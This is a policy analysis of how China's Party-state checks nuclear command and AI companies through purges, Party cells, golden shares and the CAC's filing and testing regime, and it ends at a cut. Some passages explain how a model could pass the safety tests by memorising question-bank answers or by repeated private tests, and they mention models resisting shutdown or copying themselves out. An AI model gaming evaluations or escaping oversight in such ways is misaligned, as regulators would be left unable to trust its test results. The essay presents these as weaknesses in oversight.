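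Requiring several leaders to consent can also stop working as a check, even if all of them still sign. If one program combines the data from radars and satellites and shows the same picture to everyone who must consent, they all depend on that program, like officials who all sign one colleague's report. A detector of nuclear explosions that shared no data or software with the program would be a better safeguard than another signature.

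There is little public evidence of how far China has brought AI into nuclear command. *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* (Kania, 2019) discusses AI, cloud computing, 5G and quantum communications as technologies that might affect the system. Several of these would mainly carry or protect messages, so they raise no great problem for Party approval.

Chinese military writers have argued for a decade about how much decision-making to leave to machines. They call the kind of war they expect "intelligentised", and The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) describes their aim as using AI to control the will of the enemy's top decision-makers. In 2016 Chen Hanghui, who taught at an army command college in Nanjing, predicted that people would eventually be unable to keep up with the pace of combat and would have to leave much of the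 decision-making to machines. Zeng Yi, an executive at the state arms maker Norinco, went further in 2018, suggesting that AI might displace human-dominated command. The army's own complaints about its officers support their case. Since about 2015 its press has repeated a slogan about the "five incapables", commanders who cannot, among other things, judge a situation or make an operational decision.

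Other writers are much more cautious. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, read 59 Chinese-language articles on military AI published between 2017 and 2022. Many of the writers doubted that the systems would be trustworthy in war, and some feared that mistakes could escalate a conflict. In a December 2021 position paper, Chinese diplomats called on states to keep weapon systems under human control. The army's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, argued in early 2025 that AI should be a tool for commanders, who must remain accountable for their decisions.

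Much of the disagreement probably arises because the writers have different decisions in mind. Those who want machine speed are mostly thinking about drones, air defence and electronic warfare, where a delay of seconds can lose the fight. Someone could want a machine to choose which drone to shoot down and still want a politician to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. The hard cases lie between these two. For example, the DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an automated strike on the wrong launcher, or an automated response to such a strike, could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one.

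### The statements of 2024 and 2026

When Xi and President Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement, as recorded in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The Chinese government published its own two-sentence item, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which adds the words "instead of AI" to the same pledge.

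GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called the agreement a big victory for Biden, after China had reportedly resisted any talks on nuclear arms for months. Xi probably gave up little, because Chinese leaders already wanted what the pledge describes for their own reasons. The pledge also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep it while AI ran the warning system and drew up the list of targets, and neither side offered the other a way to verify compliance.

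Two years later the subject widened to military decisions in general, at least in the American account. Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" made by "SI", the Trump administration's name for AI. In the same interview he also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If a general approves an offensive and drones then pick their own targets, that satisfies the narrow rule but probably not the broad one.

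China's record of the AI discussion is one sentence in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi calls on the two countries to communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language text has the same sentence and adds only that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", along with farm goods and energy. Neither version mentions military decisions.

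The omission is only weak evidence that Xi disagreed, because Xinhua gave most subjects of the meeting a single sentence. But it had given the 2024 nuclear pledge a separate item, and a new promise about the army would have been at least as newsworthy. Xi may have agreed to a general principle that Bessent then described in more specific terms. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (Yonhap, 2026) reports that the two governments had already agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents, which they could use to clarify what they meant. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

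### The purges

The officers who would have to carry out these promises have been losing their posts at an unusually high rate. At the end of July 2023 Xi replaced the commander of the Rocket Force, Li Yuchao, and its commissar, Xu Zhongbo, with men from the navy and the air force. The defence minister, Li Shangfu, who had earlier run weapons procurement, lost his post that October. In June 2024 the Party expelled him and his predecessor Wei Fenghe, a former head of the Rocket Force, for corruption.

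The purge then reached the officers responsible for the army's political loyalty. In November 2024 the authorities suspended Miao Hua, who ran the CMC's political work department and so had great influence over promotions and commissars. The Party expelled him in October 2025 along with eight other senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Wang Houbin, the naval officer whom Xi had put in charge of the Rocket Force two years earlier. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, and the *PLA Daily* accused both of undermining the chairman's authority. Of the seven men who made up the commission in late 2022, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the army's chief discipline inspector, had not been expelled or put under investigation.

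One reading is that the checks work. Xi removed generals who commanded vast forces, including nuclear forces, and none visibly resisted. No public evidence suggests that a warhead was moved from where it belonged. On this reading, an army that could threaten the Party would have resisted the removal of its leaders.

Yet every one of these men had passed the Party's vetting, most of them many times. The commander and commissar of the Rocket Force were removed together, so either the commissar had failed to report what was wrong or he was part of it. The replacement from outside was later removed too. Wei left the Rocket Force in 2017, and the Party took seven more years to expel him, which is very late for a check that is supposed to catch trouble early.

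The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different checks. The purges are strong evidence that the top leader can remove anyone below him. They are also fairly good evidence that colleagues posted to watch each other don't reliably report what they see. Knowing how each case came to light would help settle the matter, but the Party has not published this. If commissars' reports started the investigations, the practice of pairing them with commanders deserves more credit. Some of the charges may also have been a cover for a power struggle, in which case they are weak evidence of how well colleagues watched each other.

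Corruption mostly damages positive control, the ability to launch weapons when ordered. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported American intelligence assessments that some Chinese missiles were filled with water instead of fuel and that some silo lids would not open properly. The first claim could apply only to the older, liquid-fuelled missiles, and outsiders cannot confirm either. But Cunningham had already found military press reports of units postponing exercises until they had their best people or ideal weather, so as to score well. A missile that will not fly poses no danger of unauthorised launch, but it means that a leader may not know what his own forces can do.

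The purges have also shrunk the group that is supposed to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A rule that requires top military leaders to take part in the decision offers less protection when most of them are under investigation and the rest know they could be purged for displeasing the chairman.

### From warheads to software

Nuclear weapons suit this kind of control unusually well. China has several hundred warheads, made by state employees from material that only a few plants can produce. An inspector can count them and would notice if one were stolen. Before anyone can fire a stored warhead, several people in turn have to handle it as it moves from the mountain to a missile.

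The weights of an AI model are a file. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit network link in under fifteen minutes. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inventory of the company's data centre would not show that someone had taken a copy. When a developer publishes the weights, as several leading Chinese companies do, Beijing cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

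The state also owned China's nuclear weapons from the start, so it never had to take them from a private owner. It built the factories, employed the scientists and wrote the custody rules when it had only a handful of weapons. By contrast, companies built most of China's leading AI models and already sell access to them. Locking up warheads left China somewhat less ready for a war that the Party hoped never to fight, but locking up AI models would reduce the Party's revenue and China's growth every year. The Party's strict control of warheads is therefore poor evidence that it would lock up AI models.

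The precedent applies best to AI that depends on something physical or belongs to the army. Large data centres are expensive, hard to hide and full of chips that an inspector can count. The army can keep a model disconnected from launch systems, much as it keeps warheads in a depot away from the missiles. Missile brigades already have a command network cut off from the internet and from their office computers. If the PLA trained its own model and ran it only on such networks, the units responsible for it would have commissars and Party committees from the start.

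The people around an AI model would still need to be able to tell whether it worked. A commissar is trained to judge whether an officer is loyal. If the reports about the missile silos are right, inspectors missed faulty lids that they could have found by opening them. Faults in a model may be harder to find, because they may appear only in conditions that nobody has thought to test.

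## Party committees, state shareholdings and pressure on owners

Unlike the army, which belongs to the Party, most of the companies that build China's leading AI models belong to founders and private investors. The Party has organisations of its members among the staff, it sometimes holds a small stake with special rights, and its officials can do great damage to an owner who defies them. It cannot simply give each chief executive a commissar of equal rank, as it can with commanders in the army.

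### Cells in private companies

The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation, often called a cell, in any workplace with at least three full Party members. China's Company Law has covered these cells since 1993, and an amendment in 2005 made them mandatory, according to Kai von Carnap of the University of Trier, writing for CHOICE, a European network of China analysts. The law requires a company to provide the conditions for a cell's activities but gives the cell no vote on what the company makes or sells. Under the Party's constitution, the Party committee in a state-owned company discusses and decides major matters, while the committee in a private company guides and supervises the company in obeying the law.

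Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, in *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022), write that officials enforced the three-member rule lightly before Xi made it a priority. According to party statistics, 1.88 million non-state firms, or 73 percent of the total, had cells in 2017. Official figures for 2023 show 1.6 million cells in private companies. The lower number need not mean a decline, because the 2017 figure counts firms, including joint ventures with foreigners, while the 2023 figure counts cells. A large company may have hundreds of cells, and several small ones may share one. Von Carnap reports that experts estimate coverage in the technology industry at close to 100 percent.

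Much of the cells' work is routine. They teach staff the Party's current ideas, check that the company follows regulations and watch for disloyalty. Some also help the company get state money or try to steer its executives. Xu Zewei, the founder of the finance company 91finance, set up a cell as soon as his firm began to grow, and said it had been very good for the business. Elliott Zaagman quoted him in a 2018 article for the Lowy Institute, along with leaked remarks by Wang Xiaochuan, who then ran a search engine and later founded the AI company Baichuan. Wang expected the state to ask companies like his to sell it a stake or set up a Party committee.

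A company's Party cell gives the Party new information only if its secretary is willing to report what the chief executive would rather hide. Employees of several leading internet companies told Zaagman that their chief executives' role as head of the Party committee had become more prominent, so the committee's reports go through the person it is supposed to watch. A more junior secretary depends on the chief executive for his job, so he may also be reluctant to report problems.

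In AI companies the chief executive is less likely to fill this role, because only a Party member can. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) identifies seven Party members in a list of 52 people who led Chinese AI in early 2025, and only one of the seven is a chief executive. The count may well miss people who do not disclose their membership.

### What companies wrote into their charters

A company can give its Party committee real power by changing its charter, the document that sets out who decides what. In 2015 the Party told state-owned companies to do this, and officials later circulated model text. The instruction did not cover private companies. *Party Building or Noisy Signaling* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) examined which private companies adopted the text anyway, and how much of it they used.

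The two law professors used a web crawler to search the 2015 to 2018 filings of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, and checked the charters by hand. They divided the model text into ten provisions. Some are symbolic, such as a promise to follow the Party's constitution. Others have consequences, such as requiring the board to consult the Party committee before major decisions, or giving the Party the right to nominate managers.

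About 90 percent of the state-owned companies and about 6 percent of the private ones amended their charters. The table gives the average adoption rate for each type of provision, counting only the companies that made amendments.

| Type of provision | State-owned companies | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 96% | 92% |
| Party's part in decisions | 58% | 25% |
| Party's part in appointments | 52% | 16% |

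Most private companies that amended their charters were therefore showing loyalty while giving up little. But 37 percent of them, about 53 companies or 2 percent of all private companies in the sample, agreed that the board would consult the Party committee first. Private companies with a former official of some rank as a director or chief executive were nearly three percentage points more likely to amend their charters, a large difference when the average is 6 percent.

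More surprisingly, a tenth of the state-owned companies had not carried out a direct instruction after more than three years. Lin and Milhaupt looked for evidence that these companies were already consulting their Party committees without saying so in their charters, and found it in only 3 of 113. Outside shareholders were one obstacle. In January 2017 an amendment at Tianjin Real Estate Development failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed, and officials suspended such votes wherever the state held less than two-thirds of the shares. The company held a second vote in May, and the amendment passed almost unanimously.

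This study is only indirect evidence about AI developers. It excluded unlisted companies and those listed only abroad or in Hong Kong, so it did not cover ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent. Most of the AI start-ups did not yet exist. The data also end a year before December 2019, when the central leadership first publicly called on private companies to set up Party committees. A survey of charters today might find many more private adopters, but it would still miss any influence a Party secretary has without a written right to it.

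### One percent of a ByteDance subsidiary

According to Pearson and colleagues, the first golden share came in 2016, when the Party newspaper *People's Daily* bought 1 percent of a Beijing internet company and named a director who could veto content. The best-documented golden share is in ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

A ByteDance subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology, sold the stake. It holds some of the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao (Yang and Goh, 2021). On 30 April 2021 it registered WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology as a new shareholder with 1 percent. Three state bodies owned the buyer: a fund controlled by the CAC, the national broadcaster China Media Group and the investment arm of Beijing's city government. BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021) took these names from a database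 of company records.

The buyer paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. At that price the whole subsidiary would have been worth about $31 million, when investors valued ByteDance at well over $100 billion. The state presumably wanted the right that came with the share to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. It chose Wu Shugang, a CAC official. The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* cites a *Financial Times* report that Wu has a say over business strategy.

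One director cannot outvote two others, so his power depends largely on whether he also has a veto. Weibo, a social media company, sold a similar 1 percent stake in a subsidiary. The Asia Business Daily's *"Securing Shares and Appointing Directors"... China Directly Intervenes in Internet Companies' Management* reports that the buyer got one of three board seats and a veto over certain matters. Angela Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese technology regulation, told The Wire China in April 2024 that golden shares let the state's representative block some decisions, including mergers and stock market listings. She said these directors normally deal mostly with content moderation and help appoint the editor in charge of it, and she warned against overstating their power.

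Zhang says that having a state investor on the board helped companies obtain the licence that an online video service needs. This may explain why the state has mostly taken golden shares in media and social media companies. A developer that sells programming tools has less use for such a licence, and the state has less reason to want an editor at such a company.

The ByteDance stake is also limited to a subsidiary. When a member of Congress asked in March 2023 about a golden share in ByteDance, TikTok's chief executive answered that the Communist Party had no voting rights in the company, Business Insider India reported. His answer covered only the parent and left out the seat on the subsidiary's board. Wu has no formal vote on the parent's decisions or on a model trained by a different subsidiary. But ByteDance earns much of its money from Douyin, so a threat to the licences would put pressure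 on the parent too.

Outsiders have trouble counting golden shares because Chinese company records do not label them, according to Sayari (2026), a corporate data firm. Analysts look for clues such as a 1 percent holding or a new director with no previous connection to the company. An Alibaba subsidiary had both. A small state holding can also have a different purpose. After the 2015 stock market crash, state funds bought so many shares to support prices that they ended up with stakes in half of all listed companies.

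### Ant and DiDi

Officials can put pressure on an owner even without a party cell or a state shareholding in the company. In late 2020, Ant Group, a finance company controlled by Alibaba's founder Jack Ma, was about to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong at a valuation of more than $300 billion. On 24 October, Ma gave a speech accusing China's financial regulators of a "pawnshop mentality". Regulators summoned Ant's executives on 2 November. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale. Ma later gave up control of Ant, which now has no controlling shareholder.

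Pearson and colleagues attribute the suspension partly to Xi's displeasure at the speech. Zhang puts more weight on the central bank, which had been trying to tighten the rules for companies like Ant since 2018. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans, mostly with banks' money, so the banks would bear most of the losses if borrowers defaulted. The two explanations are compatible, since the speech may have determined the timing of something the central bank already wanted. Neither explains why the securities regulator had approved the share sale in about two months while the central bank was still drafting stricter rules. The ordinary approval process had failed as a check because the two agencies wanted different things, and the leadership then had to intervene in a much cruder way.

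Before DiDi sold shares in New York in 2021, the CAC urged it to delay the sale and examine its data security. Besides blocking the app, the CAC eventually fined DiDi 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and its two top executives 1 million yuan each. The personal fines were trivial for people so rich, and the fall in DiDi's share price must have cost them far more. Zhang thinks the case made golden shares more attractive to officials, because a state director could have vetoed the sale.

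Such pressure lets the party control a company through its owner. It is the only one of these methods that works on every company, whatever its shareholders or charter. But officials usually apply it after the company has already acted, and it depends on the owner guessing correctly what they will object to. It is also expensive. By March 2022 Chinese technology companies had lost about $2 trillion in market value from their peak a year earlier, according to Zhang's *High Wire* (2024).

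### Why regulators do too little and then too much

Zhang argues that the swings happen because Chinese regulators answer to their superiors rather than to voters or courts. While the leadership wants an industry to grow, agencies do little to restrain it because they risk looking disloyal if they obstruct it. For example, JD.com complained in 2015 that its rival Alibaba was forcing merchants to sell on only one platform, but the authorities took no serious action for five years.

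When the leadership signals that it wants a crackdown, the same agencies have strong reasons to go too far. Each wants to prove its loyalty and fears that a rival agency will take over part of its work. Courts don't restrain them, and companies rarely resist. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for the practice JD.com had complained about. After a crackdown, investors panic, growth suffers and the agencies become timid again. In December 2023 a draft rule on video games made share prices fall sharply, which surprised the officials who wrote it.

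Zhang's account resembles Zhou Xueguang's account of campaigns, but adds the stock market as what ends them. Other explanations of the crackdown focus on motive. Some critics saw it as a struggle for power before the 2022 Party Congress, while defenders saw a government catching up with monopolies that Western countries had also failed to control. Zhang accepts part of both views. Her account is better at explaining why so many agencies acted at once and why they went so far. It is weaker on timing because it does not explain what prompts the leadership's signal.

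Zhang applied the model to AI in 2024. She said the industry was at the beginning of the cycle and regulators were very unlikely to take harsh action against large AI companies. The state's intervention in the sale of the AI company Manus to Meta was about foreign ownership, so it does not contradict her. She warned in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* that lax regulation now could lead to a crisis later. Information moves slowly up the hierarchy, so regulators tend to act only once a problem has become serious. That delay did harm in consumer lending, and it would matter more with a technology that changes every few months.

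### How private the companies are

Pearson and colleagues call the present system "party-state capitalism". They argue that China's leaders once intervened in the economy mainly to make it grow, but after the 2008 financial crisis increasingly did so to keep the Party in power. The Party now uses Party cells and state money to influence private companies, and demands political loyalty from their owners. Laws add to this control. The National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, obliges every organisation to assist intelligence work, whoever owns it. Pearson and colleagues limit their argument to large companies in strategic industries and say that small firms serving the domestic market are less affected.

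*The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* (Johnson, 2023) makes the much stronger claim that Chinese firms are no longer private in any meaningful sense and that the Party uses them for propaganda, surveillance and espionage as well as industrial policy.

Other scholars describe looser ties, in which companies also influence the state. Cheng and Lim object to treating Chinese AI as a top-down project. Zhang points out that Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, first proposed the "Internet Plus" plan that the government adopted in 2015, and that technology companies hire former regulators and cultivate the academics who advise them. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that the state has less control over its own companies than people assume, and more over private ones.

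Much of the disagreement is about what counts as control. Ant and DiDi are strong evidence that the top leaders can stop almost any company when they care enough, but the same cases count against the idea that the Party directs what companies do from day to day. Johnson himself documents complex Party organisations inside Alibaba and Ant, yet if these had been running Ant, nobody would have needed to halt its share sale at two days' notice. The more careful version of the argument from Pearson and colleagues fits the evidence better, at least for the large platforms. There is much less evidence about AI start-ups.

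### DeepSeek and Moonshot

By August 2026, WireScreen could trace only 0.28 percent of DeepSeek's Chinese company to the state, through a national AI fund, and 81.6 percent to its founder, Liang Wenfeng. At the valuation of about $50 billion reported in May, the state's holding would have been worth around $140 million, or 2 percent of a $7 billion round. Fortune (2026) had exaggerated the state's role when it reported in May that DeepSeek's first outside money had come from the Chinese government, with a state chip-industry fund leading the round.

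Unlike the commercial investors, who reportedly accepted units without votes and agreed not to sell for five years, the fund received voting rights. A 0.28 percent vote cannot outweigh an owner with four-fifths of the company, so the stake would matter only if the fund also had a veto or a board seat, as the state has at Weibo's subsidiary. State investors have since put in more money in the October round, but their share still appears to be below 5 percent.

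Chinese government bodies own shares in Moonshot only indirectly, through funds that invested in it. WireScreen traced the investors in each fund and found 18 government bodies with a combined 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Chinese company. Sixteen are provincial or local, including the finance bureau of Shenzhen and the city government of Yangzhou, and together they hold 9.4 percent. The other two, the national pension fund and the central government's asset commission, hold 8.7 percent, nearly half of the total state share.

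These holdings probably give the state less control than its 1 percent stake gave it at ByteDance's subsidiary. A pension fund that invests in a venture fund normally lets the venture fund's manager vote the shares, and it may have had no say in the decision to invest in Moonshot. The figures also leave out any holding company abroad, because Chinese records do not show its shareholders. The state's holdings in Zhipu are easier to see. According to Zhipu's listing prospectus, government bodies hold 4.9 percent and Tsinghua University holds 3.5 percent.

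Little is publicly documented about Party cells at DeepSeek or Moonshot, but both companies very probably employ enough Party members to need one. About one Chinese adult in eleven belongs to the Party, so a company of 200 people chosen at random would have about 18 members. Confirming that a cell exists would not show whether its secretary sees safety test results or has any part in deciding when to release a model.

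For now, Liang is the most obvious person at DeepSeek for officials to hold responsible. The state has invested in the company on terms that leave him in charge, whereas regulators made Ant give up having a single controlling owner, partly because they thought such companies were prone to serious misconduct. Officials can easily tell whom to summon after a bad DeepSeek release, but no other shareholder has enough votes to stop Liang beforehand.

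## Filing, testing and registration of AI services

Officials can stop DeepSeek or any other developer from offering a model to the Chinese public as a chatbot. A company must file such a service with the CAC and in practice cannot launch it until the CAC accepts the filing. This is the state's most regular check on AI developers. It applies regardless of who owns the company and comes before release, whereas DiDi's punishment came afterwards.

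### From a news app to chatbots

The rules grew out of a dispute over a news app. ByteDance's Toutiao used an algorithm to pick stories for each reader, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December its founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was not a media company and did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily* replied in an editorial that algorithms made editors-in-chief even more necessary.

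*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) traces the first of China's AI rules to this dispute. The Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao let software choose the stories. In April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app. The later rules on recommendation algorithms put people back in charge of the most visible pages by requiring companies to let staff change lists of top searches and hot topics by hand.

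The authorities then added rules as new products appeared.

| Rule | In force | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | A register of algorithms, and a user's right to switch recommendations off |
| Deep synthesis (AI-made text, images, sound and video) | January 2023 | Labels, checks on prompts and outputs, and filing by firms that supply the technology |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Duties covering training data and answers |
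| Labelling of AI content | September 2025 | Visible labels, and hidden ones in the file |
| National safety standard | November 2025 | Numerical tests for data and answers |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | A general article on AI research, ethics and risk monitoring |
| Companion AI | 2026 | Duties for services that imitate a person |

The Cybersecurity Law is the only item in the table that the national legislature passed. Ministries and standards bodies issued the others and can revise them fairly quickly. The companion rules appeared in draft in December 2025, and an overview published the following April, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Han Kun Law Offices, 2026), included the final version. Scientific American reported that the draft would require a service to tell users they were dealing with AI when they logged in and again every two hours.

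### Which services have to file

The duty to file applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which roughly means that they could influence what many people think or help them act together. The regulations do not define the phrase. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) finds that in practice it covers all AI services open to the public, including image generators and the interfaces that let outside programmers use a model.

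The generative AI rules exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a model and let its own engineers use it for months, even as an agent that writes and runs code, before it has to file anything under these rules. The exemption protects research, but it also delays the CAC's check. If a model could harm its developers or copy itself out of the company's computers, the danger would begin well before the company applied to launch a chatbot.

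Companies that offer their own models file nationally with the CAC. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed only needs to register with a local CAC office, a simpler procedure used mainly to keep a record. The older register of algorithms still exists, so one chatbot can appear on two official lists.

### From finished model to public release

A company that has trained a model and wants to release it as a public chatbot first does its own assessment of the model, normally against the national standard. Its submission must name its legal representative, who acts for it in law, and an employee responsible for the algorithm. The company also sends identity documents for both people, proof that the employee works there, and a letter of commitment. Officials therefore know whom to hold responsible before the chatbot is released.

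The company applies through the local CAC office. An application for a large model includes the service agreement, the rules for the workers who labelled the training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Local officials consult the company repeatedly and test the model. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this stage, so a company that disagrees with the officials probably has few legal grounds for an appeal.

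The national CAC then completes the filing and publishes the service's name and number. Filing is formally a kind of record-keeping, but Sheehan reports that in 2023 officials began to treat it more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. The CAC's public notices do not name the officials who approved each service. The full file may not identify them either, although it does show who is responsible for the chatbot at the company.

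At launch, the company must prominently display the model's name and filing number. Some app stores will not list a new AI app without this number. The company must then label what the chatbot produces, accept complaints, and suspend users who keep entering prohibited material. It also needs enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. It must report any change to its filing details within ten working days, and it should repeat its own safety assessment after an important update to the model.

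### The tests in the national standard

The tests come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on generative AI services issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It is formally a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark large models have to meet in practice. It lists 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover harm to other people's rights, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and errors in sensitive uses such as medicine.

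| What is tested | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | – | 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | – | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
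| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test prevents a model from passing by refusing to discuss anything political. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model must answer nearly all of them. The 90 percent mark applies to the model's answers before any filter removes the bad ones. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it every week.

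A sample of 1,000 answers is large enough to make lucky passes rare. If 88 percent of a model's answers are acceptable in the long run, it will average 880 acceptable answers per sample, with a standard deviation of about 10. About 3 percent of the time, it will reach the 900 needed to pass. A model with a true rate of 92 percent will fail about 1 percent of the time. The refusal tests are less precise because their samples are smaller. A model that refuses in the long run only 93 percent of the questions it should refuse will still pass about one time in ten.

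Repeated testing raises the chance of passing by luck. If a company could test its 88 percent model 20 times in private, drawing a new sample each time and reporting only the best result, it would have a more than 40 percent chance of passing at least once. A regulator can prevent this by running the test itself or by requiring the company to report every attempt.

The pass mark also applies to the average across all the risks, so a model can pass while doing badly on one of them. The question bank needs only 50 questions on each political risk. In a bank of 2,000, a model could get all 50 questions about subversion wrong and still score 97.5 percent. An official who approved such a model would risk losing his job, so reviewers presumably look at the answers as well as the score. None of the 31 categories directly covers a model that resists being shut down or deceives its developers, and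 the tests grade only what a model writes, not what it does when it can use other software.

### How a company can prepare

Companies know the format of the test well in advance. The standard was based on a technical document from February 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translated by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology), which already had sections on the keyword list and both kinds of question bank. Companies also put together their own questions, and the standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again.

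Training a model on the questions it failed is sensible if it learns something general from them, but it can also produce a misleading score. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives acceptable answers to 80 percent of all questions of this kind, and so fails 400 of the 2,000 in the company's bank. If engineers train it to give approved answers to 240 of those 400, it will score 92 percent on the bank. If it has only memorised the answers, it will still score about 80 percent on new questions, and would almost certainly fail a test made up of them.

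Whether the filing process can detect this depends on who writes the questions for the official test. If the local CAC office uses its own questions and keeps them secret, memorising will not help much. If the office samples from the company's question bank, the test will mostly confirm the company's own result. Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials check submissions, and doubt that the authorities can verify everything they ask for.

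Ben's Bites' *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that specialised agencies now help AI companies pass the test. "Ideological test" is a slight exaggeration, since only 400 of the question bank's minimum of 2,000 questions must concern socialist core values. The existence of these agencies doesn't prove that companies are cheating, because firms everywhere hire consultants to deal with complicated rules.

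The testing may have made Chinese chatbots safer in some ordinary respects. Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, which reproduces part of another *Journal* report, from December 2025, cites foreign researchers who found that Chinese models were often safer than American ones by some measures. The Chinese models produced less violence and pornography and were less likely to steer people towards self-harm. The comparison cannot show how much of this came from the filing rules, since companies might have removed pornography anyway.

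### What the registers show

The number of filed services has grown about twentyfold in less than three years. The table combines figures from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

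| End of month | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In September and October 2026, companies filed 133 new services, about 15 a week, and registered 224 new apps, so most of the newcomers were building on models that officials had already approved. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) put the capital's share of filed models at 30 percent in January. If that share held, Beijing's office was forwarding four or five filings a week. At that pace, the office has time to ask a standard set of questions about each model, but probably not to investigate each one at length unless it has a large technical staff.

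The CAC counts the services that complete filing but not those it rejects or those that give up, so outsiders cannot calculate how often officials refuse. A company that spends six months revising its model to satisfy officials also looks the same in the statistics as one that passes immediately.

Pi and colleagues studied the register of algorithms, which is much longer than the list of generative AI services. By November 2025 it had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, about three-quarters of which had registered only one algorithm. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23. DeepSeek had two, the first of which appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company became famous. Some local governments pay companies to register. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm, which gives small firms a financial reason to register, apart from any fear of the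 CAC.

The study compares this register with Britain's, which has almost the opposite design. Britain's covers algorithms that government bodies use, and had about eighty records in 2025. Departments describe their own systems, nobody reviews the descriptions before they go online, and a department that fails to register a system can still use it. Anyone can search the records and read them in full. In China, companies give regulators detailed technical information, but regulators publish only basic facts, such as the company's name and the algorithm's purpose, in batches of Word documents.

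Each design has a weakness that the other would partly fix. In 2022, two British police forces registered a tool for predicting domestic abuse and promised to add an impact assessment before using it. By 2025 they had not updated the entry, and the public could learn only from other sources that the project was on hold. A Chinese regulator could have penalised them for this. But if a Chinese official approves a model without reviewing it properly, journalists and researchers cannot find this out from the register. Pi and colleagues did not try to measure whether either register makes algorithms safer.

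### Who shapes the rules

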